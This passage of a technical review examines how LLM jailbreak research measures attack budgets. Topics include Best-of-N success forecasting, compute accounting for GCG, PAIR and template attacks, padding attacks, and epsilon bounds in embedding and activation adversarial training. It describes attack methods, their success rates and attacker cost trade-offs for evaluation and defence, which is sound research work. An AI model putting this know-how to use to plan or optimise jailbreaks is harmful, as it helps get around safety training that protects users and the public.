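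These differences can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the random text changes used in Best-of-N with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often on the first try, but the random changes had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

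### Forecasting large budgets from small ones

Ten thousand tries at every request is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from fewer. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law,

−log(ASR@B) = a · B^(−c),

where a and c are constants estimated from the data. (The power law for many-shot jailbreaking has a similar form, but there the variable is the number of examples inside one prompt.) The two published figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 samples and 78% at 10,000, show what the formula implies. A curve through both points gives 62% at 1,000 samples and 88% at 100,000. Each tenfold increase in the budget roughly halves −log(ASR), so success keeps rising but more and more slowly.

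Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 samples and used it to forecast the attack's success rate at the full budget. The forecast error averaged 4.6 percentage points across text, images and audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for models where the final success rate was high.

Feng and colleagues derived a similar law from an assumption about how p varies between requests. Their method, SABER, assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The last row of the table uses α = 0.25 and β = 1. Averaging (1 − p)^B over a Beta distribution gives, for large B,

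1 − ASR@B ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · B^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The left-hand side is the share of requests still unbroken after B tries, and α sets how quickly it shrinks. When ASR is close to 100%, this is almost the same as the formula of Hughes and colleagues.

To use the method, a tester makes n tries at each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that worked best in most tests starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only α for the forecast:

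1 − ASR@B ≈ (1 − ASR@n) · (n / B)^α.

For example, the fitted α for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini was 0.37 with one of the two judges. If 80% of requests had succeeded after 100 tries, the forecast failure rate after 1,000 tries would be 20% × 0.1^0.37, or about 8.5%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 points. A simpler method, which estimates p for each request separately and applies the repeated-trial formula, had an average error of 12.04 points. The simpler method treats a request as impossible to break if none of the 100 tries succeeded. But if p is 0.005, 100 tries have a 61% chance of producing no success, while 1,000 tries will almost certainly produce at least one.

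The choice of judge could change the measured attack success rate by more than SABER's error. For random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, the measured success rate with 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000) was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

The same formula can run backwards. Instead of asking how often an attack succeeds within a fixed budget, Budget@τ asks how many attempts per request it takes to reach a success rate of τ:

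Budget@τ ≈ n · [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α).

This turns the budget from a choice that researchers have to defend into a result they can report. A provider could compare "95% of requests fall within 480 attempts" with the number of attempts it expects to allow. The estimate is sensitive to α, however. With α = 0.37, halving the share of unbroken requests takes 6.5 times as many attempts. With 0.16, the value for ADV-LLM on the same model and judge, it takes 76 times as many. (Feng and colleagues write in one place that a small α means a quickly growing risk, but their formula implies the opposite.)

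The published checks of Budget@95% are also less demanding than the tests of ASR@1000, because they extrapolate less far. From 200 tries per request, SABER predicted budgets of 466, 382 and 197. The true values were 484, 320 and 223, all less than two and a half times the 200 tries.

### When the forecasts fail

In a Beta distribution p is never exactly 0, so SABER predicts that every request will eventually succeed. Some may never succeed, for instance because a filter blocks every version of them. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of requests can never succeed, so ASR@B levels off at 1 − π. But it may not be possible to estimate π from the data, since a request that has failed 100 times could be impossible or merely difficult. The second and fourth rows of the table have the same success rates after one try and after ten, but differ by 34 points after 1,000. A tester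 who sees how often each request succeeded could tell those two rows apart, but could not tell requests with p = 0 from requests with p = 0.0001. If a fifth of requests can never succeed, no budget will reach a 90% success rate, but the standard formula for Budget@τ will still return a number.

The Beta curve doesn't always fit, either. It passed Feng and colleagues' statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations, and the other three tended to have unusually many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that Best-of-N follows a clean power law, and attributes the faster growth reported for very large budgets to the limited size of the datasets. Once the attacker has made enough tries to have a good chance at the hardest request in a set of 159, the unbroken share falls exponentially, regardless of what would happen with a larger set.

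Adaptive search breaks the assumption of independence. PAIR and TAP use each failure to write the next prompt, so the tenth attempt may have a better chance than the first, or a worse one if the search is stuck. The attack of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also learns from earlier scores. Against gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model, it obtained an answer with the judge's highest harm score on 28% of requests within 10 attempts, 46% within 50 and 72% within 100. Independent tries with fixed probabilities could hardly produce that curve. The easy requests would fall first and leave the hard ones, so the unbroken share could never shrink faster later on than it did at the start, and the first two figures would put a ceiling of about 62% on the third. The test had only 50 requests, so chance may account for some of the gap, and the speeding-up disappears when the second-highest score also counts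 as a success. Still, someone who had stopped at 50 attempts and extrapolated would have forecast much too little. (This paper writes "ASR@5" for the share of requests that reach a harm score of 5, not for success within five attempts.)

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

ASR@B counts a request as a success if at least one of B tries succeeds. A stricter measure counts it only if every try succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all B succeed is p^B. With p = 0.2 and ten tries, the probability of at least one success is 89%, while the probability of ten successes is about one in ten million. As the number of tries grows, ASR@B approaches the share of requests that can ever succeed, and the stricter measure approaches the share that always do.

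When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful Best-of-N prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Many of the attack's successes are due to chance, so its 89% success rate on GPT-4o does not mean that the attacker has 142 prompts that work reliably.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a strict measure and test it with four attacks, including Best-of-N, PAIR and TAP, on five open-weight models. They report in the abstract that ASR can fall by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt has to succeed more than once. In the detailed results, ASR falls by 12 to 24 points when a success requires ten harmful verdicts instead of one. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it gave the same answer the same verdict each time. The experiment therefore shows that a single verdict from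 a randomly sampling judge inflates ASR, which is a good reason to fix the judge's temperature at 0, but it provides little evidence about whether the target model would comply again.

The appropriate measure depends on the harm. If the danger lies in a piece of information, such as instructions for making a weapon, one success is enough, because the attacker can save the answer and pass it on. ASR@B is then the right measure, provided that the attacker can recognise the successful answer among the failures. In the experiments a judge does this, but a novice with a thousand answers about chemistry may not know which is correct.

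Someone who wants fraudulent messages in bulk needs many successes, but some attempts can fail. If each call works 20% of the time, a usable message takes five calls on average, so the success rate per call determines how much each message costs. Someone who sells a jailbreak prompt also needs it to work fairly often, but the buyers can retry too.

The strict measure suits cases where one failure stops the attacker. A provider might ban an account after one suspicious request, or an attacker might want an AI agent to carry out a chain of harmful actions in which any refusal ends the attempt. If each of 20 steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 12% of the time. If the attacker can retry a failed step, the lenient measure applies to each step, and allowing three tries per step raises the chance of completing the chain to 98%.

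## How is the attacker's computation counted?

A limit on target calls does not cover anything the attacker does between calls. Standard GCG runs hundreds of optimisation steps on a copy of the model and then calls the target once, while PAIR calls the target at every step. GCG therefore makes far fewer target calls, but it usually needs far more computation. The difference matters most when attackers run the target on their own hardware, because no provider can count their calls and computing time may be their only limit.

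### Steps, seconds, tokens and FLOPs

The simplest measure is the number of optimisation steps, but step counts are comparable only between runs of the same method with the same settings. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares the computation needed for one step with that needed to sample one 256-token answer from the target. A step of BEAST took as much computation as 45 answers, a step of GCG as much as 92, and a step of AutoDAN as much as 322.

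Wall-clock time matters to anyone who rents a processor by the hour, but it depends on the hardware, the software and how many prompts run in parallel. BEAST normally stops after one minute, but Boreiko and colleagues replaced that rule when comparing attacks because it made BEAST's results incomparable with the others. The number of tokens doesn't depend on the hardware, but processing a token takes about ten times as much computation on a 70-billion-parameter model as on a 7-billion-parameter one.

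FLOPs, or floating-point operations, are the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Researchers usually estimate them from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens L:

forward pass ≈ 2 × N × L

backward pass ≈ 4 × N × L

A forward pass runs the model on some text. For a model with N parameters, it takes about 2N operations per token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as many. These estimates leave out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which is small for short prompts but grows with length. Totals also depend on whether researchers assume that work on the unchanged part of a prompt is stored and reused. Beyer and colleagues assume this, but Boreiko and colleagues don't in their comparison of perplexity filters.

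Checking published totals against the formula can reveal discrepancies. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) reports 0.53 TFLOPs (trillion FLOPs) per successful jailbreak on a model with 70 billion parameters. By the standard estimate, each token takes 0.14 TFLOPs, so 0.53 TFLOPs would cover fewer than four tokens. Harmful answers are usually much longer than that, so the figure presumably measures something else or is in different units.

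### One GCG step and one PAIR step

Take a target with 7 billion parameters, a prompt of 100 tokens including the suffix, and answers of 250 tokens. With the settings of Zou and colleagues, a GCG step consists of:

- one forward and one backward pass to get the gradients, at 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 100 FLOPs, or 4.2 TFLOPs;
- 512 forward passes to try the candidate replacements, at 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 100 FLOPs each, or about 717 TFLOPs in total.

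In a PAIR step, the target processes 350 tokens to read the prompt and write an answer, which takes 4.9 TFLOPs. If the attacker's model and the judge also have 7 billion parameters and process 1,000 tokens each, they add 14 TFLOPs apiece, for a total of about 33. The GCG step takes about 22 times as much computation, nearly all of it to try candidates.

A full GCG attack of 500 steps takes about 360,000 TFLOPs and one call to the target model. A PAIR attack at its limit of 90 calls takes about 3,000 TFLOPs, so GCG uses about 120 times as much computation despite making far fewer calls.

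The ratio of compute between a GCG step and a PAIR step varies with the set-up. Beyer and colleagues count a PAIR step as equivalent to 35 sampled answers, so a GCG step takes only 2.6 times as much compute. Their attacker's model was larger than the target (13 billion parameters against 8 billion), which increases the compute per PAIR step, and reusing stored computations reduces the compute per GCG step.

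The usual 500 steps for GCG come from Zou and colleagues' original settings. Boreiko and colleagues adopt this number without giving a separate argument for it, while Beyer and colleagues report GCG after 250 steps. Each step takes the same amount of computation, so an attack with 500 steps takes twice as much as one with 250.

### Plotting success against computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose replacing a single success rate with a risk-compute curve. They run an attack at each step limit from one to ten and plot the share of requests broken against the average FLOPs spent per request. An attack stops at its first success, so easy requests add little to the average. They summarise each curve by its "compute to 50% risk", the average FLOPs per request at the smallest limit that breaks at least half of the requests.

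They tested ten models on 200 requests from *HarmBench*, with GCG, PAIR and an attack that picks at random from eight hand-written templates. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. It leaves out the tenth model, which they attacked only with suffixes made on another model. The Tulu 3 models come from four stages of one training process: the base model, supervised fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (RLVR).

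| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
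| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR and the templates had almost the same success rate, but to reach 50% success, PAIR needed 1.7 times as much computation as the templates and GCG needed 17 times as much. Among the Tulu 3 models, the one from the SFT stage was the hardest to break, and later training undid some of its protection. After reinforcement learning for safety, Qwen3-4B took more computation to break with PAIR and slightly more with templates, but it was easier to break with GCG. The computation needed also varied with the kind of harm. For the safety-trained Qwen3-4B under the template attack, harassment and bullying required the most, about five times as much as cybercrime. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the 100 requests of a second benchmark, JailbreakBench.

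Ehghaghi and colleagues also conclude that size protects a model against GCG much more than against templates. GCG's computation rose twentyfold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, while that of templates rose only 2.8-fold. Much of this contrast comes from how they count computation. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so every token takes about 15 times as much computation, and most of GCG's computation goes to running the target. Most of a template attack's computation goes to running the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that needs the same amount whatever the target. A 250-token answer from the 0.5-billion-parameter model takes only 0.25 TFLOPs, so the judge must account for nearly all of the 8 TFLOPs in the table. A real attacker could read the answer instead of running a judge. The success rates are better evidence for the conclusion, since GCG's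 fell from 99% to 73% and the templates' only from 99% to 94%.

The absolute values may also be unreliable. The paper gives the judge's average input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. One judgement at that length takes about 32 TFLOPs, which exceeds seven of the nine template figures in the table, even though every request needs at least one judgement.

### What a limit of ten steps can show

Ten steps are 2% of GCG's usual run. The suffix starts as 20 exclamation marks, and each step replaces at most one of them. The model gives its first answer before any replacement, so at most nine tokens have changed by its tenth answer. Ehghaghi and colleagues also try 128 candidates per step instead of 512. By their formula, a step on a 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 200 TFLOPs, so GCG's figure of 400 TFLOPs for Qwen2.5-7B corresponds to an average of about two steps per request.

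The results therefore describe only the beginning of GCG's search. The paper records "not reached" as infinite computation, but it only means that ten steps were too few. Longer runs can change which model looks safer. Beyer and colleagues tested GCG on two specially hardened models, sampling 50 answers per request. After five steps, the attack had succeeded on 7% of requests for a Llama 3 model and 4% for a Llama 2 model. After 250 steps, it had succeeded on 11% for the Llama 3 model and 52% for the Llama 2 model.

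The same limit weakens a finding about closed models. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. (In one passage, they instead name an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model as the source of the suffixes.) The suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success levelled off within the ten steps, which they take as a sign that more computation would not have helped, but this is weak evidence because at most nine tokens were changed.

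Other researchers allow far more computation. *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents design new attack algorithms, gives each attack 10^17 FLOPs against an 8-billion-parameter model and 10^18 against a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller budget is 250 times the 400 TFLOPs in the table.

None of the attacks in the table takes enough computation to deter anyone. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed three to ten hours on one graphics processor to run ten steps of GCG on 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. PAIR and the templates took 9 to 18 seconds. The curves can rank attacks by how much computation they use, but researchers would have to extend them to budgets that an attacker might not have to find out whether the computation required would stop an attacker.

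### Finding a prompt and sampling answers

An attacker can use computation to find a better prompt or to sample more answers to the same one. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing models, reports the number of forward passes, the elapsed time and the FLOPs separately for each use. Best-of-N uses almost all of its computation for sampling, while GCG uses almost all of its computation to find a prompt.

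A single total hides what happens when an attacker reuses a prompt. Let F be the cost of finding it, S the cost of one answer, p the probability that an answer is harmful, and m the number of harmful answers the attacker wants. The average cost of each is then

F/m + S/p.

By the ratio that Beyer and colleagues measured, 250 steps of GCG take as much computation as sampling 23,000 answers. Suppose the resulting prompt works half the time and the attacker can reuse it for many requests. A single harmful answer then takes the equivalent of about 23,000 samples, but if the attacker wants 10,000 harmful answers, each takes about 4.3. Random sampling with a success probability of 1% takes 100 samples per harmful answer, however many the attacker wants. GCG therefore uses less computation in total once the attacker wants more than about 235 harmful answers.

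Beyer and colleagues found that most attacks sample far too few answers for an attacker who wants only one harmful answer. Generating GCG's single answer takes less than 0.01% of the attack's FLOPs. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG succeeded on 46% of requests with five steps and 50 sampled answers, compared with 37% with 250 steps and one answer. The shorter run used as much computation as generating 510 answers, and the longer run as much as generating about 23,000. Across the attacks they tested, sampling more answers reached the same level of harm with up to 100 times less computation. Much of the apparent progress of some attacks also came from repeated sampling, because only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts as they ran.

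Optimisation can still make later samples add more to an attack's success. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that success normally grows slowly, as a polynomial in the number of samples, but that an adversarial prompt can make the growth exponential.

### Many short prompts or a few long ones

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, describe a trade-off within sampling. Their attack puts a harmful request in front of a long, harmless text on a related topic. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the success rate on 80 *HarmBench* requests from 23.7% to 58.8%. Longer prompts use up more of a token budget, however. If the budget is B tokens, the request takes 100 and the padding L, the number of attempts is

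N = B / (100 + L).

With 10,000 tokens, an attacker can make 100 attempts with a 100-token prompt, or nine if each prompt also has 1,000 tokens of padding. A padded attempt uses as many tokens as 11 short ones. By the formula for repeated tries, the chance that at least one of 11 short attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₀)^11, where p₀ is the chance that a single one does. Padding helps the attacker if p, the chance that a padded attempt succeeds, is higher than that. If p₀ is 1%, p has to be above 10.5%. If p₀ is zero, padding helps whenever p is above zero.

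Shah and colleagues estimated p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 100 runs of each request. They then calculated the chance of at least one success within a given budget and averaged it over the requests. Some padding was better than none at every budget they tried. The best length was 1,000 tokens for a budget of 10,000, and 10,000 tokens for a budget of 50,000, which allows about five attempts instead of the 500 possible without padding. The effect depends on the model, and on Mistral-7B padding lowered the success rate slightly, from 58% to 54.5%.

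The budget omits the computation used to generate the model's answers and to write the padding. Counting the answers would narrow the gap between short and padded attempts. If each answer takes 250 tokens, 10,000 tokens allow 28 short attempts or seven padded ones, so padding reduces the number of attempts by a factor of about four instead of 11. Counting the writing of the padding would widen the gap. Shah and colleagues describe this writing as a one-time computation that a smaller model can do, but the attack builds the padding from keywords in the request, so each new request needs its own. If a model of the target's size wrote 1,000 tokens of padding, that would use a tenth of the smaller budget.

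### When defenders spend more as well

Counting raw FLOPs makes large models look robust because they take more computation to run. Beyer and colleagues therefore divide by the number of parameters when they compare models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) instead expresses the attack's computation as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model. Training a model with N parameters takes a forward and a backward pass, or 6N FLOPs per token, so pretraining on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs. An attack that runs T tokens through the model uses 2NT FLOPs, which is a share of T/(3D). The model's size cancels out, so the same number of attack steps uses the same share on any model that trained on the same amount of text.

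Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* as finding that larger models were not consistently more robust, while more attack computation predictably raised success. The paper also found that, across the sizes tested, when defenders doubled the computation used for adversarial training (training the model on attacks), attackers had to increase theirs by less than a factor of two to keep the same success rate. Larger models benefited more from this training, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage. These are rates of change and don't show which side is ahead at a given moment. Defenders also need to train a model only once, while attackers who can't reuse prompts must repeat their computation for every request.

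Defenders can also spend computation when the model answers, by letting it reason first. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that many attacks on OpenAI's o1 models succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, with some exceptions. Measuring attacks only in FLOPs would exaggerate such a benefit, because if a model writes 2,500 tokens of reasoning before a 250-token answer, generating its output takes 11 times as much computation even if the reasoning does nothing for safety.

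Later studies disagree about which attacks use computation most efficiently. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four kinds of attack by FLOPs and fitted each with a curve that rises and then levels off. Attacks in which a model rewrites prompts tended to be more efficient than those that optimise tokens. Boreiko and colleagues had found the opposite. In their results, random search over tokens achieved the highest success for its computation, and PAIR did poorly. However, random search starts from a long hand-written template, and the FLOP count excludes the work of writing it.

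A FLOP count also leaves out the attacker's skill, because two attacking models of the same size use the same number of FLOPs per token, however capable they are. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that more capable models were better attackers. Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

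### Objections to counting FLOPs

He, Wen and colleagues (2026) object in *Fair ASR* that outsiders cannot calculate the FLOPs of a closed model, because its size is generally secret. The same problem can arise when counting the attacker's computation. *Claudini* limits the computation for each experiment in its agents' search for better algorithms. In one run, the agents made 100 attempts at 10^15 FLOPs each, or 10^17 in total. But Claude Opus 4.6, which designed the algorithms, is a closed model, so the total computation used to invent the attack is unknown.

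Someone who reuses a published jailbreak needs no computation to find it. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack of zero FLOPs, and that counting FLOPs misses some of the effort behind hand-written templates. They reply that companies are likely to fix their newer models against known jailbreaks, which would soon make these less useful. This is a reasonable answer for a chatbot that a company keeps updating, but no one can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The uncounted effort also complicates the finding in *Risk Under Pressure* that template attacks use the least computation. The figure of 23 TFLOPs covers only using the templates, although writing them took most of the effort.

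He and colleagues also object that a single total treats unlike resources as interchangeable. In the earlier example, 1,000 TFLOPs are enough for about 200 answers from the target or less than one and a half steps of GCG. A company that runs the target would see the 200 requests but not the GCG steps. He and colleagues therefore set the budget in calls to the target, though they concede that this measure leaves out the number of tokens and the work of writing templates.

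Researchers also disagree about whether making an attack require more computation counts as a defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the effort needed to break it. They argue that increasing the computation attacks need could be as effective as lowering their success rate. Boreiko and colleagues distrust this reasoning. Filtering by Llama 2-7B's own perplexity instead of bigrams made their adapted attack need 4.5 times as much computation but no less successful, and they think the extra computation gives a false sense of security. A work factor is only useful if attackers can't easily find a more efficient method, and 4.5 is a small one. Beyer and colleagues cut the computation needed for existing attacks by up to 100 times just by sampling more answers.

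## How large may changes to a model's internal representations be?

The attacks described so far produce text, because a chatbot's users can't enter anything else. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector called an embedding, and each layer turns the vectors it receives into new ones, called activations. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can change these vectors directly. Gradients then become much more useful, because the attacker can follow them to a vector between token embeddings and use it without converting it back to a token.

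Some attacks slightly shift the embeddings of the words already in the prompt. Others add a soft prompt, a short run of extra vectors that the attacker optimises freely and that needn't correspond to any words. A third group changes the activations at one or more layers instead of the input. Embeddings, soft prompts and activations are all continuous, so researchers can again limit the size of the change with an epsilon ball, though many choose not to.

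### What epsilon means inside a model

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, define the ball for a prompt of n tokens. If E(v_i) is the embedding of the i-th token, the attacker may replace it with

E(v_i) + δ_i, where ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every i from 1 to n.

In their experiments, ‖δ_i‖ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared components. The limit applies to each token separately. With ε = 0.1, the changes to a 100-token prompt can therefore have a combined length of up to 0.1 × √100, or 1. If the same ε limited the whole prompt, each token could move by only 0.01 on average. Readers can't tell from "ε = 0.1" alone whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole prompt.

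The same limit ε on changes to embeddings can be stricter for one model than for another because embeddings, unlike pixel values, have no common scale. If the average embedding has length 1 in one model and length 4 in another, a change of 0.2 is 20% of the average length in the first model and 5% in the second. This difference may have nothing to do with robustness. If a developer multiplied every embedding by four and had the first layer divide by four, the model would give exactly the same answers, but the same ε would allow only a quarter of the effective change. Xhonneux and colleagues avoid this problem by setting ε as a fraction of the model's average embedding length.

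The budgets are small fractions of the average embedding length, between 0.05 and 0.3. For two embeddings of average length to lie within a tenth of that length of each other, their cosine similarity must be at least 0.995, so the ball around a prompt will usually contain no other text. The ball around an image, by contrast, contains a vast number of other images that an attacker could submit. Showing that a model withstands every change within an embedding ball therefore doesn't show that it withstands even one reworded prompt. Experiments are needed to establish whether the two kinds of robustness are related.

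### How three papers from 2024 chose their settings

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, set no limit on the size of the perturbation because they wanted to see a model's worst-case behaviour. They added 1, 5 or 20 free vectors after a harmful request and optimised them for 200 steps, or for 100 steps when trying to recover knowledge a model was trained to forget. They didn't explain these step counts, but the attack needed only nine steps on average to make a model begin to comply.

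The step count also limits the region an attack can search, even when the attack has no stated ε. Each step changes every component of a vector by 0.001, so after 200 steps no component has moved by more than 0.2. For Llama 2-7B, whose embeddings have 4,096 components, that is a Euclidean distance of at most 0.2 × √4096, or 12.8. After nine steps, the distance is at most about 0.58.

Using more vectors didn't always make the attack more successful. On Llama 2, the share of requests with at least one success during the optimisation rose from 89.4% with one vector to 100% with 20. But when Schwinn and colleagues optimised one soft prompt for many requests at once, the final prompt's success rate on Vicuna fell from 85.4% with one vector to 71.2% with 20. They attribute such drops to overfitting, where the model gives the opening words the attacker aimed for but no useful answer after them.

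During training, Xhonneux and colleagues use a ten-step attack to shift the prompt's embeddings so that a harmful answer becomes more likely, and the model learns to refuse despite the shift. In the main text, they set ε at 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-mini, 0.075 for Zephyr and 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2, but an appendix lists 0.3 for Gemma and Phi-3-mini under CAT, one of their two training methods. They say they lacked the computing power to search more fully for good settings. Training with a single large attack step worked about as well as training with ten. With CAPO, their other method, GCG's success rate on Gemma fell from 70% to 7.5% after one-step training and to 17.5% after ten-step training, a gap of four requests out of 40.

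The need to keep the model useful limits ε in training. Xhonneux and colleagues report that larger values made Gemma more robust and less capable, but in their appendix they describe the opposite. As ε rose from 0.0125 to 0.1, the model became easier to attack with GCG and scored higher on a general knowledge test. Phi-3-mini answered 97.5% of 40 harmless requests before CAT training and 65% after.

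Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb activations instead. After trying different layers, they settled on four evenly spaced ones, each with its own limit ε on the size of the perturbation. They chose these limits by trying a range of values in every experiment, but don't report the final values. In one experiment on making a model forget dangerous knowledge, they had to use a smaller ε when attacking an earlier layer, because otherwise the model failed to learn the task at all.

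They also question the shape of the ball, calling it "arguably unnatural" because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A perturbation of length 1 may be routine in one direction but unlike anything the model normally produces in another. To correct for this, they rescaled the space so that activations varied equally in all directions, applied ε there and converted the result back. In a test of making a model forget the Harry Potter books, this preserved more of the model's general ability but removed less of its knowledge of the books.

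### Settings since 2025

Later papers mostly reuse this approach. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) applies bounded changes to activations to make a model answer consistently when a user rewords a question. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains against random changes of a standardised size, which need no search. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives difficult examples more weight in training but leaves the embedding attack unchanged.

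*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) follows earlier work on latent adversarial training and sets ε, the bound on changes to internal representations, to 6.0. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) sets ε to 2.0 for three models from different developers. It attacks layers at the same relative depths in each model but doesn't adjust ε for each model.

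| Work | What the attack changes | Bound on length | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Soft Prompt Threats* | 1, 5 or 20 added vectors | none | 100 or 200 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | every embedding in the prompt | 0.05 to 0.3 of the average embedding | 10 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | activations at four layers | chosen by trial, no value given | not given |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | embeddings and activations at layers 8, 16 and 24 | 6.0 | 16 |
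| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | activations at four layers | 2.0 | 8 |

A bound of 6.0 isn't necessarily looser than one of 2.0, since the models and layers differ. To compare them, a reader would need to know the typical length of the activations at each layer.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) does test its choice, using Qwen3-8B. Attack success kept falling as the training ε grew, but with little further gain beyond 1. Among single-layer attacks, those on layers 8 to 16 were the most useful for training. The paper reuses the resulting settings unchanged for other model families. The plateau is a good reason not to worry about the exact value of ε on Qwen3-8B, but it gives less assurance about a model whose activation vectors are, say, five times as long, where the same ε could fall well short of the plateau.

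### A cheap substitute for text attacks

Researchers usually perturb embeddings during training because it takes less computation than searching for adversarial prompts. R2D2, an earlier training method introduced with *HarmBench*, runs GCG during training. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 forward and backward passes for each of its adversarial examples, against 20 for each of theirs. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT.

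Their tests on 40 *HarmBench* requests show that CAT training can achieve these savings and still protect models against text attacks. The table gives attack success rates before and after training.

| Model | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% |

The protection seems to come from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's objective but without perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, or one request. But the protection transferred much better to GCG than to PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. Even polite rewordings, made without optimisation, succeeded 15% of the time on the trained Mistral model.

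Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well models resisted the embedding attack and how well they resisted GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks could reduce the computation needed for testing. The evidence is weak because the correlation and its p-value of 0.0075 together imply a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. The Mistral results also show that a model with a low GCG score can have a much higher PAIR score, so the correlation with GCG doesn't justify replacing text attacks in general.

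Sheshadri and colleagues found broader protection when they combined embedding and activation perturbations. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR succeeded 14.3% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 3.3% after the combined method. GCG's success rate fell from 3.9% to 0.9%, while the model's score on the general knowledge test dropped from 63.9% to 61.3%. They didn't test the two kinds of perturbation separately on that model, so we can't tell how much the activation perturbations added. They could still find successful attack prompts by hand.

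*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) adds some theoretical support by deriving a guarantee against text jailbreaks that improves as the perturbation radius used in training grows. This result concerns only the direction of the effect. To read ε as a measure of robustness to text, a tester would need to know that a model that withstands a particular ε will also withstand, for example, 90 calls of PAIR, and none of these papers establishes that.

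### A worst-case check, and the case of circuit breakers

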